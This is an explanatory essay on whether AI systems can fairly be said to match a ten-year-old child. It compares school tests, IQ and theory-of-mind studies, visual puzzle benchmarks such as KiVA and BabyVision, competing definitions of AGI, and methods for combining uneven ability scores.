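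"The level of a ten-year-old" can mean that a system passes the school tests that ten-year-olds take, that it matches them across all their abilities, or that it learns new things as fast as they do from as little experience. Replacing the age with a percentile does not make clear which of these abilities the system is supposed to have.

School tests are the clearest comparison. PIRLS, an international study of reading, and TIMSS, which covers mathematics and science, test large national samples of pupils in their fourth year of school, when most are about ten. Both use a scale with a centre of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. But the company has to name a country, because average scores differ widely. In the 2021 round of PIRLS the average was 587 in Singapore and 288 in South Africa, a difference of three standard deviations. A system could beat the average pupil in South Africa and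 still fall far short of the average in Singapore. Another limitation is that reading and arithmetic are close to what language models are trained to do.

Matching a child across all abilities is a much larger claim, because it includes physical and social skills as well as schoolwork. No single standard test covers all of these, although the simulated household tasks in the Beijing standard cover a few. A system that can write essays but fails at jigsaws would not meet this claim, because an ordinary ten-year-old can do both.

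Learning speed is a separate matter, because a system may know a great deal and still learn slowly. Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Concepts is All You Need*, argue that acquiring knowledge matters much more for AGI than having it. On that view, an assessor should ask how many rounds a system needs to learn a game nobody has played before, rather than whether it can play a certain card game.

Voss and Jovanović reported a small test of this kind from August 2023. They gave Aigo's system and two chatbots 419 simple statements, such as that Tina wants a dog and a cat, followed by a correction that she wants only the cat. They then asked 737 questions. Aigo's system answered 89% correctly, Anthropic's Claude 2 answered 35%, and OpenAI's GPT-4 answered less than 1%.

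The result is weak evidence about any age level. Aigo chose the test, both rival systems are long out of date, and the version of GPT-4 used could hold only 8,000 tokens in context. No child took the test. A ten-year-old would probably forget many of the 419 statements, so a score of 89% may reflect database-like recall more than the way a child learns.

The experience that a system had before the test matters too. If a child hears 15,000 words a day, the total by the age of ten is:

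15,000 × 365 × 10 ≈ 55 million words

A child who hears 15,000 words a day will have heard about 55 million by age ten, though households differ and anything from 20 million to 100 million is plausible. Alibaba said it trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. That is very roughly 27 trillion words, or about 500,000 times the child's total.

Voss makes a similar comparison when he writes that humans don't need 10 trillion words to learn language. He says that teaching his system to the level of three- and four-year-olds took less than ten person-years of work and no spending on cloud training. If he published the number of words in its lessons, outsiders could compare it with a child's total. That number could leave out some text, because Voss and Jovanović published a plan in 2023 to use existing large language models and Wikipedia to help develop the system's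 store of knowledge. If they did, the text that trained those models also contributed indirectly.

Counting words is somewhat unfair to machines, because a child also sees, touches and moves, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution. A language model's training text also covers many languages and subjects that no ten-year-old knows, and the model can often pick up a new task from a few examples. An assessor should therefore report background experience separately from practice on the new task. A model that learns a card game in ten rounds, after training on trillions of words, may match a child in the practice it needed but not in total experience.

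### Why one score reveals more about a child than about a machine

Binet's tests were useful because each indicated more than the skill it tested. He and Simon heard of a nursery school where the pupils practised the date every day, yet none could give it in full. Most children could not do this until they were nine. Knowing the date was therefore a sign of wider development in children, which drill could not easily produce. A watch can show the date without having the mind of a nine-year-old.

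The watch violates measurement invariance, the condition that a score means the same thing in two different groups of test-takers. For test-takers of equal ability, the chance of passing an item must not depend on the group:

P(pass | ability, child) = P(pass | ability, machine)

Many items on children's tests probably fail this condition. Binet and Simon expected a seven-year-old to repeat five digits from memory, which takes effort for a child but is trivial for a computer. An item can also be harder for one group of children than for another, for instance because they learned different things at school. Psychologists look for such items by comparing children from two groups who have the same overall ability. They cannot easily do this with a company's model, because it is one system rather than a group and they have no independent measure of its ability.

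A valid score on one ability must also predict untested abilities, and children's scores often do. A girl who reads like a typical ten-year-old can probably also pack a school bag, partly because she has lived for about ten years in a human body among other people. Scores on different mental tests also correlate, so a person who is above average on one is usually above average on the others. The English psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904 and attributed it to a general factor, g.

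Researchers estimate the general factor from people's scores on several tests by finding the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for the largest share of the differences between people. In human samples this share is typically 40 to 60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Psychologists disagree about what the general factor represents. Kovacs and Pléh contrast the view that a total score measures a real general ability with the view that it is only an average of separate abilities. Stern himself later criticized reliance on IQ and pointed out that two people with the same IQ usually have different profiles.

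Krakauer applied the same method to AI models instead of people. He collected published scores for 39 language models on 14 benchmarks, from 2019 to 2025. Nineteen of the models had scores on all five of his core tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The general factor accounted for 90% of the variance in scores on these five tests. If the tests were unrelated, it would account for about 20%.

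Much of the 90% reflects the passage of time. Newer models do better at everything, just as older children do better than younger ones, and this alone makes the scores rise together. After Krakauer removed the trend, the share fell to 77%. The share also fell between periods, from 92% among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024 to 77% among seven from April to September 2024. He attributes this later fall to specialization, as developers began to use different designs and to train models specifically for programming. For the next period he found 64%, but on four tests and with only four models, which he says is too few to confirm a second factor.

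Even the lower figures are above the human range, so a company could fairly cite them as evidence that AI abilities tend to rise together. But they do not support assigning models an age level, because a correlation describes how models compare with one another, not with people. Suppose three models score 80, 85 and 90 at mathematics and 2, 4 and 6 at jigsaws, so that the two sets of scores correlate perfectly. A child who scores 40 at mathematics and 88 at jigsaws is far below every model at mathematics and far above every model at jigsaws.

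The benchmarks also test only knowledge, reasoning and programming, so the general factor gives no information about whether a model can pack a suitcase or comfort a friend. Even within that range, programming and difficult general knowledge were almost uncorrelated (0.04) in one of Krakauer's comparisons. He acknowledges that models share much of their training data and that developers aim at known benchmarks. Either could make scores rise together without a common ability. His sample includes only large language models. Aigo says it is building a different kind of system, and nobody has shown that abilities correlate in the same way there.

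Krakauer goes further and argues that some AI abilities come at the expense of others. When he subtracts the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between the five tests become negative, and the average is −0.24. Much of this results from the subtraction itself. Because the five tests have nearly equal weights in the factor, what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero. Five quantities that vary equally and add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. The negative average is therefore no evidence that a model has to become worse at arithmetic to become better at science. The individual correlations may be more informative, since competition mathematics and graduate science still correlate at 0.59.

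A company that wants to infer untested abilities from a child-level score would have to show that those abilities correlate with the score in its own system. It could do this by comparing many versions of the system, but testing those abilities directly would usually be easier.

### The case for child levels

Childhood may still be a good model for building an AI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested that researchers try to program a child's mind and educate it, instead of programming an adult's. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages, and so would be easier to imitate. Researchers could teach one "child machine", see how well it learned, and then try a better one. Turing had taught such a machine a few things, but he considered his teaching methods too unorthodox for the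 experiment to count as a success.

Turing was proposing a way to build a machine, and he did not assign it an age. Voss and Jovanović argue that an early general AI would do badly on benchmarks that require specialized skills or wide knowledge, even if its foundations were sound. Tasks for small children require little knowledge, so they could reveal progress that a graduate science exam would miss.

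The order of development may also matter. Voss expects the early lessons to prepare the system to learn from books largely unaided. If each stage depends on the previous one, a system that fails a four-year-old's tasks may fail at later stages too. An age level also describes such a system better than it describes a language model, because it shows how far the system has progressed through its curriculum.

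The strength of this argument depends on how much of a child's experience the developers try to reproduce. Voss and Jovanović think that a highly effective AGI could manage with a view of a computer screen, text or sound, and a mouse and keyboard. They cite Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, as people who achieved a great deal despite such limits. Turing had also cited Keller to argue that a child machine would not need eyes or legs.

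Keller's case shows that a mind can develop without sight or hearing, but she explored the world by touch and movement, and Hawking became ill only as an adult. Neither case shows that a system without a body will pass through the stages of childhood in the usual order. Language models have reached research mathematics without following that order, so it is not the only one that leads to advanced abilities.

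Aigo has also changed the names of its levels. In 2023 Voss and Jovanović planned to reach a "High School" level and then a "Graduate" level. About two years later Voss described progress in years of age, starting at three. He had removed the system's hand-written rules in the meantime, which may explain the lower starting point, but he has published no scale that connects the two sets of levels. Voss and Jovanović also wrote in their 2023 paper that outsiders should ideally develop the benchmarks. Aigo's age levels would be more credible if the company followed that advice.

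## What tests of AI systems against children have found

People have given children's tests to AI systems they did not build, from a preschool IQ test in the early 2010s to visual puzzles in 2026. In most of these tests, a system did well on some items and badly on others, and the age it appeared to match depended on which items the testers counted.

### An IQ test for four-year-olds

ConceptNet is a database of common-sense facts that volunteers entered on the web, each stored as two concepts and a relation between them, such as that a fawn is a deer. The psychologist Stellan Ohlsson and three colleagues gave it the verbal part of the Wechsler IQ test for children aged four to seven. They published preliminary results in 2013 and a full account in *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues, 2015).

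A psychologist normally reads the questions aloud and the child answers freely. ConceptNet could not take the test that way, so the team wrote just under 500 lines of code to turn each question into concepts, query the database and return the highest-scoring answer. Ohlsson then marked the answers with the publisher's scoring guide. There were five subtests. The publisher keeps the real questions secret, but the team made up similar ones:

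- Vocabulary: "What is a house?"
- Information: "Where can you find a penguin?"
- Similarities: "Pen and pencil are both ___."
- Word Reasoning: name a thing from up to three clues.
- Comprehension: "Why do people shake hands?"

IQ is scored relative to age, and ConceptNet has no age, so the researchers had to choose one. Scored as a four-year-old, ConceptNet had a verbal IQ of 100, which is average. Its score fell to 88 when it was treated as a five-year-old and 72 as a seven-year-old.

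ConceptNet's scores varied widely across subtests, despite its average score of 100. On each subtest, children of a given age average 10 points, with a standard deviation of 3. Compared with four-year-olds, ConceptNet scored 13 on both Vocabulary and Similarities (better than about 84% of them), 10 on Information, and 7 on both Word Reasoning and Comprehension (better than about 16%).

An examiner can calculate the test's verbal IQ from three of the five subtests, as long as at least two come from a core group. ConceptNet scored at the 50th percentile of four-year-olds on the standard three, the 79th on its best three, and the 21st on its worst three. The rules allow all three selections, so a company could get a more flattering score without cheating.

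The scores were also less stable than a child's would normally be. An earlier version of the database had scored 19 on Similarities, the highest possible score. After a minor update that added about 5% more concepts, it scored 13, a drop of two standard deviations.

ConceptNet's mistakes were also strange. When a practice question asked why people put on sunscreen in summer, it answered that sunscreen is used for "box". Another practice item described a big yellowish-brown African cat whose males have a mane, and the program's five best guesses were dog, farm, creature, home and cat. A four-year-old might not know the word "lion", but would be unlikely to suggest a farm. Ohlsson and colleagues concluded that their results did not show that ConceptNet had a four-year-old's verbal abilities. They recommended using the test to compare AI systems and find their weak points, which is easier to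 defend.

They also mentioned a program T. D. Evans wrote in the 1960s, which solved picture analogies from an IQ test about as well as the median American student somewhere between ninth and twelfth grade, or roughly ages 14 to 18. Judged by age levels alone, AI would have gone from high school back to preschool in fifty years. The results differ because Evans wrote his program for that kind of analogy, while ConceptNet's creators had probably never considered the Wechsler test.

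### A chatbot that claimed to be thirteen

A stated age can also make judges more forgiving. In June 2014 the University of Reading held a Turing test at the Royal Society in London. One of the programs, Eugene Goostman, posed as a thirteen-year-old boy from Odessa. After five-minute text conversations, 10 of the 30 judges took it for a human. The organisers, who had set the pass mark at 30%, announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time.

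Posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy helped the program because judges could attribute wrong answers to his age and clumsy English to his nationality. The judges only had to decide whether they were talking to a person. Nobody measured whether the program knew what thirteen-year-olds know, so the result is no evidence that it had reached their level.

Any company that claims a child's level can make the same excuse when its system fails at something, by replying that a ten-year-old would fail too. An assessor can check this by giving ten-year-olds the same question and comparing their mistakes with the system's. ConceptNet's "farm" is a mistake that ten-year-olds would not make.

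### The dispute over false beliefs

Large language models made such comparisons much harder to interpret, because they produce fluent answers and were trained on a lot of text about children's tests. The best-known dispute concerns theory of mind, the ability to understand that other people have beliefs and wishes of their own. Psychologists have used false-belief tasks since 1983 to find out when children acquire it. In one such task, a character finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. The child knows about the popcorn and has to work out that the character expects chocolate.

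Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, gave tasks of this kind to 11 language models. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks so that the models could not recall published examples, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about the same share as six-year-olds. The figure for children came from earlier studies, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), so no six-year-old took the same forty tasks.

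The age also depended on the scoring rule. In the first version of his paper, from February 2023, Kosinski reported that a GPT-3 model from November 2022 had solved 93% of his tasks, as a nine-year-old would. For the version published in 2024, he added control stories in which the character's belief is true, and counted a task as solved only if the model answered all eight variants correctly. The same GPT-3 model then solved 20%. The stricter rule kept it from passing by always giving the answer that the classic story calls for.

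Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, had shown why such controls matter. He took false-belief stories that GPT-3.5 could solve and changed a detail that removed the false belief. In one story, he made a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn. The model still often answered as if she expected chocolate. Anyone who keeps track of what the character sees should find the transparent version easier, because she and the reader now know the same thing.

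Ullman's result shows that passing the standard tasks does not establish that a model has a child's theory of mind, at least for the model he tested. It is weaker evidence that language models cannot follow beliefs at all, because he tested an older model than GPT-4, and a model may also fail because it does not account for people being able to see through a transparent bag, which is a mistake about bags rather than beliefs. Kosinski left open whether the ability had emerged in language models without anybody designing it or the classic tasks had never measured it properly, which would be a problem for psychologists as well as for AI companies.

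A better design gives children and models the same questions. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn and colleagues, 2023) did this with 11 models and children aged seven to ten. It used harder material than the bag-of-popcorn test, including stories about what one person thinks another believes, and sentences not meant literally. GPT models often did better than the children. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a 2024 comparison in which GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and beat them at understanding irony.

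By 2024, the best models could probably answer written questions about other people's minds at least as well as most ten-year-olds, although small changes to a story could still confuse some of these models. The tests used written stories, so they didn't measure whether a model could pick out the important facts from a face, a tone of voice and what happened at lunch, as a child does when she notices that a friend is upset.

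### Visual puzzles that preschoolers can solve

Children have done best against AI models on tests of vision. *KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024), by a team that included developmental psychologists, showed children and models a toy or household object before and after a change. The object might turn red, double in size, rotate, flip into its mirror image, or gain or lose a copy or two. The children and models first chose what had changed about the object, and then how. Finally, they saw a different object and chose which of three pictures showed it after the same change, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

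The team tested 42 children aged three to five, who answered ten items each, and 250 adults. The strongest model, the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1, beat the children at recognising that an object had changed colour or rotated. It did worse than the children at applying a mirror-image change, or a change in the number of objects, to a new object.

The models had trouble applying the rules as well as finding them. When the researchers told them the correct rule for number, rotation or reflection, they still made mistakes, and two solved examples did not help either. o1 tended to fail on the same items as the children, and it also had trouble with the items that took adults longest. This suggests that its errors were not random, but it does not show that the model and the children solve the items in the same way.

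KiVA is one of the fairer comparisons. The children got simpler wording, but KiVA found that this wording did not help the models. Other choices probably did help the humans. KiVA gave them a practice item with feedback and excluded anyone who failed it three times. The first two questions probably helped too, because children in a separate experiment did worse on the last step without them. Children gave only 84 answers for each kind of change, so the standard error is roughly 5 percentage points and small differences between the children and a model mean little.

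The result supports only the claim that a leading model of late 2024 was worse than preschoolers at two kinds of visual analogy. Ten-year-olds would presumably have done at least as well as the preschoolers, but none took the test.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BabyVision*, included ten-year-olds. Their full test has 388 questions of 22 types, such as following a tangled line to its end, finding the piece that fits a gap, or counting the blocks in a partly hidden stack. They tried to choose images that require little language or cultural knowledge. Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered 94.1% of the questions correctly. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, answered 49.7% correctly. It got only 20.5% of the block-counting questions right, while the adults got all of them right.

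Children took a short version of the test with 20 questions. The researchers tested 20 children at each of the ages three, six, ten and twelve, and gave each group one 45-minute class period. The Decoder estimated from their chart that the three-year-olds scored about 40%, the six-year-olds about 65% and the twelve-year-olds about 88%. The ten-year-olds presumably scored between the last two. Gemini scored about 45%, and the other leading models scored below the three-year-olds.

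The average three-year-old got more than half of the questions wrong, although the paper's summary describes the tasks as ones that even three-year-olds solve effortlessly. Each of the 20 questions is worth five percentage points, so Gemini led the three-year-olds by about one question and trailed the six-year-olds by about four. The children all came from one school, and a three-year-old may lose interest well before 45 minutes are over, which would lower the youngest group's score for reasons unrelated to vision.

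### How quickly the visual gap closed

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 and published new results for the full BabyVision test. According to Kimi (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9% and Kimi K3 85.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.2%, up from the 14.2% its predecessor Opus 4.5 had scored in the January paper.

| | Short test | Full test | Full test with Python |
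|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year-olds | about 40% | – | – |
| Six-year-olds | about 65% | – | – |
| Twelve-year-olds | about 88% | – | – |
| Adults with a degree | – | 94.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 12% | 14.2% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | about 20% | 34.4% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 45% | 49.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | – | 81.2% |
| Kimi K3 | – | – | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 88.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | – | 90.5% |

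The empty cells matter as much as the numbers because the children took only the short test and the models of mid-2026 took only the full one. The newer models could also write and run Python programs while they worked. With these, a model could enlarge part of a picture or follow a line through a maze pixel by pixel.

These results don't show how much of the improvement comes from Python and how much from better vision. Moonshot's table gives scores with and without Python for some other visual tests, and the effect varies widely. On MMMU-Pro, a set of academic questions with images, Python raised Fable 5's score from 81.2% to 86.5%. On ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles, it doubled the score from 23% to 46%. BabyVision's tangled lines and hidden blocks seem more like ZeroBench's puzzles, but that is a guess.

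Whether a model should be allowed to use Python depends on the claim being tested. Children follow a tangled line with a finger, which nobody would regard as cheating, but using a program to solve the maze is more like handing the puzzle to somebody else. Assessors should exclude Python if they want to know what the model can see, but allow it if they want to know whether a product can read a metro map.

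The scores may also reflect practice, because Chen and colleagues released the questions publicly and developers may have trained on them or on similar puzzles. The team collected 1,400 training examples to study how much such practice helps. Another reason for caution is that five of the researchers worked at Moonshot AI, which also ran the July comparison. However, the company had little to gain from inflating its rivals' scores, and two rivals scored higher than its own model.

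The best systems with tools have probably caught up with ten-year-olds on this type of puzzle. Fable 5's 90.5% is close to the adults' score, and ten-year-olds are unlikely to do much better than well-educated adults. January's finding that the best model trailed six-year-olds is therefore out of date, at least for systems that can use Python. It would be easy to test the comparison with ten-year-olds directly by running the current models on the 20 questions that the children answered, once with Python and once without.

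### Tong Tong and the Tong test

These researchers each compared AI systems with children on one kind of ability. BIGAI, the Beijing institute, made a much broader claim when it likened the whole mind of its virtual child, Tong Tong, to that of a three- or four-year-old. According to Yan, BIGAI trained the character using its own operating system and programming language.

The evidence the public saw came largely from scenes in a simulated home. South China Morning Post's *World’s first AI child unveiled in Beijing by award-winning Chinese scientist* described how Tong Tong straightens a crooked picture frame and fetches a stool if it hangs too high. When somebody spills milk, Tong Tong finds a towel and wipes up the mess without being told to. In a video, the institute also said that the character has its own joy, anger and sorrow, and can tell right from wrong.

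The scene with the milk could show that Tong Tong understands what people want, or it could equally come from a rule to fetch a towel whenever there is liquid on the floor. An outsider could distinguish the two with small changes like Ullman's, such as having somebody pour the milk into a bowl for the cat, or leaving only a guest's clean scarf within reach. A child of four will usually see that these situations are different. A recorded demonstration cannot answer this question, because the developers choose the scenes.

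*The Tong Test*, a paper by the institute's researchers, proposes a more systematic method. It puts an AI in a virtual environment where it has to deal with objects and other characters, and it tests values as well as abilities. The results are supposed to place the system on one of five levels on the way to AGI. Software generates the tasks, in principle without limit, so a developer cannot memorise them. This is an advantage over BabyVision, whose questions anyone can download.

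To convert a level on the Tong test into an age, the institute would have to test three- and four-year-olds in the same virtual rooms and record how many tasks they complete. The Beijing standard shows that such a comparison is possible, but Tong Tong is not listed in its annex or on the institute's leaderboard.

Outsiders would also need to know what Tong Tong receives from the simulation. A program that gets a list such as "cup, on its side, milk on floor" has a much easier task than one that must recognise the spill in an image. An institute that builds the rooms, the character and the test could supply such a list without intending to deceive anyone. The claim that Tong Tong resembled a three- or four-year-old may therefore have been a fair summary of internal tests, but other people could check little beyond the behaviour in the videos.

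### Ahead of a ten-year-old and behind a toddler

AI systems have shown a mix of abilities unlike that of a child of any age. They are far ahead of ten-year-olds in factual knowledge and mathematics, and have often beaten children aged seven to ten on written questions about beliefs and irony. On visual puzzles, the best models scored below six-year-olds at the start of 2026 and are now probably close to adults when allowed to use Python.

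The models did worst on simulated household tasks, such as the jigsaw in the Beijing standard, where they performed far below children of unstated age. Current systems may do better, and the visual results are a reason not to assume that such a gap will last.

There is hardly any evidence on other abilities that children have. None of these studies tested whether a system can learn a new card game in a few minutes at a table with children, or comfort a child who has lost. KiVA comes closest to measuring how well a system learns, because each item requires working out a rule from a single example.

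A single age is misleading when a model's abilities are uneven. Chen and colleagues mention that Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions from 30 disciplines. The same model did only slightly better than three-year-olds on their short visual test. Describing it as being at the level of a ten-year-old would underestimate its ability in chemistry and greatly overestimate its ability to trace a tangled line.

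The company could reasonably reply that users care about what a system can do for them, and that a high average is very useful even if the system's abilities are uneven. Someone who wants help with a contract is unaffected if the system cannot count hidden blocks, and people with uneven abilities do useful work all the time. Users can also learn to avoid the weak areas, or tools can make up for them, as Python seems to have done for visual puzzles.

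The reply works best when the tasks are separate, and fails when one job needs every ability in turn, as packing a school bag requires both finding the books and closing the zip. Suppose a household job has ten steps. One system completes nine of them 99% of the time and the tenth only 20% of the time, for an average of about 91%. Another completes every step 90% of the time. Although the first system has the slightly higher average, if the steps are independent it finishes the whole job in only about 18% of attempts (0.99<sup>9</sup> × 0.2), compared with about 35% for the second (0.9<sup>10</sup>).

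## Choosing among definitions of human-level AI

Whether an uneven system counts as human-level depends on which abilities matter and how far strength in one makes up for weakness in another. Published definitions of AGI differ on both points. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) notes that a survey two decades ago had collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. When Jensen Huang first said, in March 2026, that AGI had been achieved, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) pointed to recent research papers that disagreed and proposed new ways to measure AGI. Most of the argument is now about four kinds of definition, based on paid work, performance across many tasks, a profile of mental abilities, or speed of learning, though some people would rather drop the term.

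### Paid work

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides this into two requirements: the system must be capable across different kinds of work, and it must do the work without a person directing every step.

The threshold "most" could mean most tasks, most jobs or most of the wages employers pay. A system that outperformed people at 60% of the tasks in every job but could not do the rest would meet the threshold for tasks but not for jobs, because it could not do all of any job.

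The definition also leaves open whether the system only has to be able to do the work or must already be doing it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. Their median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116. The dates are probably out of date, but the 69-year gap between them shows how much the distinction matters.

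OpenAI has published results relevant to its own definition. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multi-step workflows. These figures show progress in autonomy, but they don't measure what share of paid work Astra can do better than people. According to Business Standard, OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim of AGI. Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026) reported that Greg Brockman left users to decide whether Astra qualifies.

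Ten-year-olds do hardly any paid work, so this definition is of little use for judging a claim to match one.

### Performance across many tasks

Google DeepMind's 2023 framework, *Levels of AGI*, defines a series of levels instead of a single threshold. It grades the breadth of a system's abilities separately from its level of performance. A "Competent AGI" does most non-physical tasks at least as well as the median skilled adult, while an "Expert AGI" must reach the 90th percentile. Aguilera Briones reports that the framework placed leading language models at the first level, "Emerging AGI", and that no public system had reached "Competent AGI", the level closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

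The comparison with skilled people is more demanding than it sounds, because "skilled" means having the skill in question. An assessor would compare the system's translations with those of people who know both languages, and its programs with those of programmers. Hardly anyone reaches the median in most skilled fields, so a system could fall short of Competent AGI and still have a wider range of skills than any individual.

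*Levels of AGI* also treats autonomy separately. A system that did excellent work only under close supervision could therefore reach a high level on its scale without meeting OpenAI's Charter definition. The framework did not include a fixed set of tests, but Google DeepMind proposed a testing protocol in 2026.

### A profile of mental abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its ten abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built up over decades by analysing which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together. Each ability contributes up to ten points to a score out of 100. The team adapted tests designed for people and gave them to two OpenAI models.

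| Ability | Example of what it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a connected text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | Working out a hidden rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keeping track of a changing list of digits | 2 | 4 |
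| Storing long-term memories | Recalling a story or film later | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | Producing ideas quickly, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Noticing what is missing from an object | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

A score of 100 means AGI. This approach is useful because it shows where a system is weak, and anyone can repeat the assessment by hand with better tests. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 but gained no points for storing new memories.

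Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, and no fact about the mind requires them. The threshold is also stricter than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. To score 100, a system must pass everything from calculus to judging simple patterns in music, and many well-educated adults would fail at one or the other. They deliberately excluded physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, so the score doesn't predict how many jobs a system could take over.

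### Speed of learning

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. On his view, a child who plays passable chess after one afternoon shows more intelligence than a program that needed millions of games, even if the program is more skilled. He measures efficiency by the skill gained from a given amount of experience, giving more weight to harder, less familiar tasks. The definition has no score at which a system becomes AGI, so assessors compare systems with people who are new to the same tasks.

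In 2025, the best entry in the ARC Prize competition solved 24% of a private set of puzzles that people find easy, according to Aguilera Briones. Progress since then has been fast. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that Astra, using the harness that suited it best, needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than human players on ARC-AGI-3.

The number of actions measures efficiency only from the start of the game. Chollet's definition also accounts for what the system practised beforehand, which is much harder for outsiders to find out. The games also cover only part of what people mean by general intelligence. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told ACS, the Australian Computer Society, that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, and that the word "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test.

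### Dropping the term

If no test can settle whether a system is AGI, people could stop asking and describe what it can do instead. Aguilera Briones calls this the deflationary position and notes that the head of OpenAI has questioned whether the term is useful, while the company raises money on the promise of building AGI. The philosopher W. B. Gallie described concepts, such as those in politics and art, that combine description with praise, so people keep disputing them however much evidence they have. "Intelligence" has some of the same features.

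Dropping the term would end many arguments about words, but people would still disagree about when advanced AI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, given the same data and the same definition, often reach very different conclusions about this. Companies will also keep using the term, and some contracts depend on it, so investors and regulators still need to know what each company means by it.

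### Combining uneven scores

A company that reports one overall score must combine its results for separate abilities, and the method can decide the verdict. Suppose that a system scores 90% on eight abilities and 10% on two. The arithmetic mean, which Hendrycks and colleagues use, is:

(8 × 90 + 2 × 10) ÷ 10 = 74%

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root:

90<sup>0.8</sup> × 10<sup>0.2</sup> ≈ 58%

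The minimum is 10%. The table compares this system with one that scores 60% on everything, and with GPT-5's ten scores from 2025.

| Method | Eight at 90%, two at 10% | All ten at 60% | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 74% | 60% | 57% |
| Geometric mean | 58% | 60% | 0% |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 42% | 60% | 26% |
| Harmonic mean | 35% | 60% | 0% |
| Minimum | 10% | 60% | 0% |

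The uneven system ranks first only on the arithmetic mean. The right method depends on how people will use the system. The arithmetic mean is right if each request needs just one ability and all ten are needed equally often. In that case, if the scores are success rates, the uneven system will handle 74% of requests. If a job needs all ten abilities in turn, the geometric mean is better, because the chance of finishing the job is the product of the ten success rates, and the geometric mean ranks systems in the same order as that product. The minimum suits work in which any weak point is dangerous.

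The averaging method also affects what developers work on. Under the arithmetic mean, raising any ability by ten points adds one point to the total. Under the geometric mean, raising a strong ability from 90% to 100% adds 0.6 points, while raising a weak one from 10% to 20% adds 4.2.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied several of these methods to the scores from *A Definition of AGI*. GPT-5 received 58% on the arithmetic mean (a point more than in the original), 16% on the geometric mean and 0% on the harmonic mean. Fourati prefers a summary that covers the whole range of methods. It starts from the generalized mean of n scores s:

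M<sub>p</sub> = ((s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) ÷ n)<sup>1/p</sup>

M<sub>p</sub> is the arithmetic mean when p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean when p = −1. The lower p is, the more a weak ability pulls down the result. Fourati averages M<sub>p</sub> over all p from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

The 16% should not be taken literally. Because GPT-5 scored zero at storing memories, its geometric mean is also zero, as in the table. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with the equivalent of 0.0001%. With that floor, the ten scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published give about 15%, but with a floor of 1% they give 39%, even though the model's performance is the same. The preferred figure of 24% also depends on the floor, and on the decision to stop at p = −1.

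Fourati points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results of about 10% to 18% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support because the two percentages measure different things, so there is no reason to expect them to be close.

Fourati simulated a model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% at storing memories, GPT-5's weakest ability. On the original scores, this change would raise the arithmetic mean only from 57% to 60%, but the geometric mean from about 15% to 54%. If memory is a bottleneck for everything else, the arithmetic mean could greatly understate the value of a modest improvement in it.

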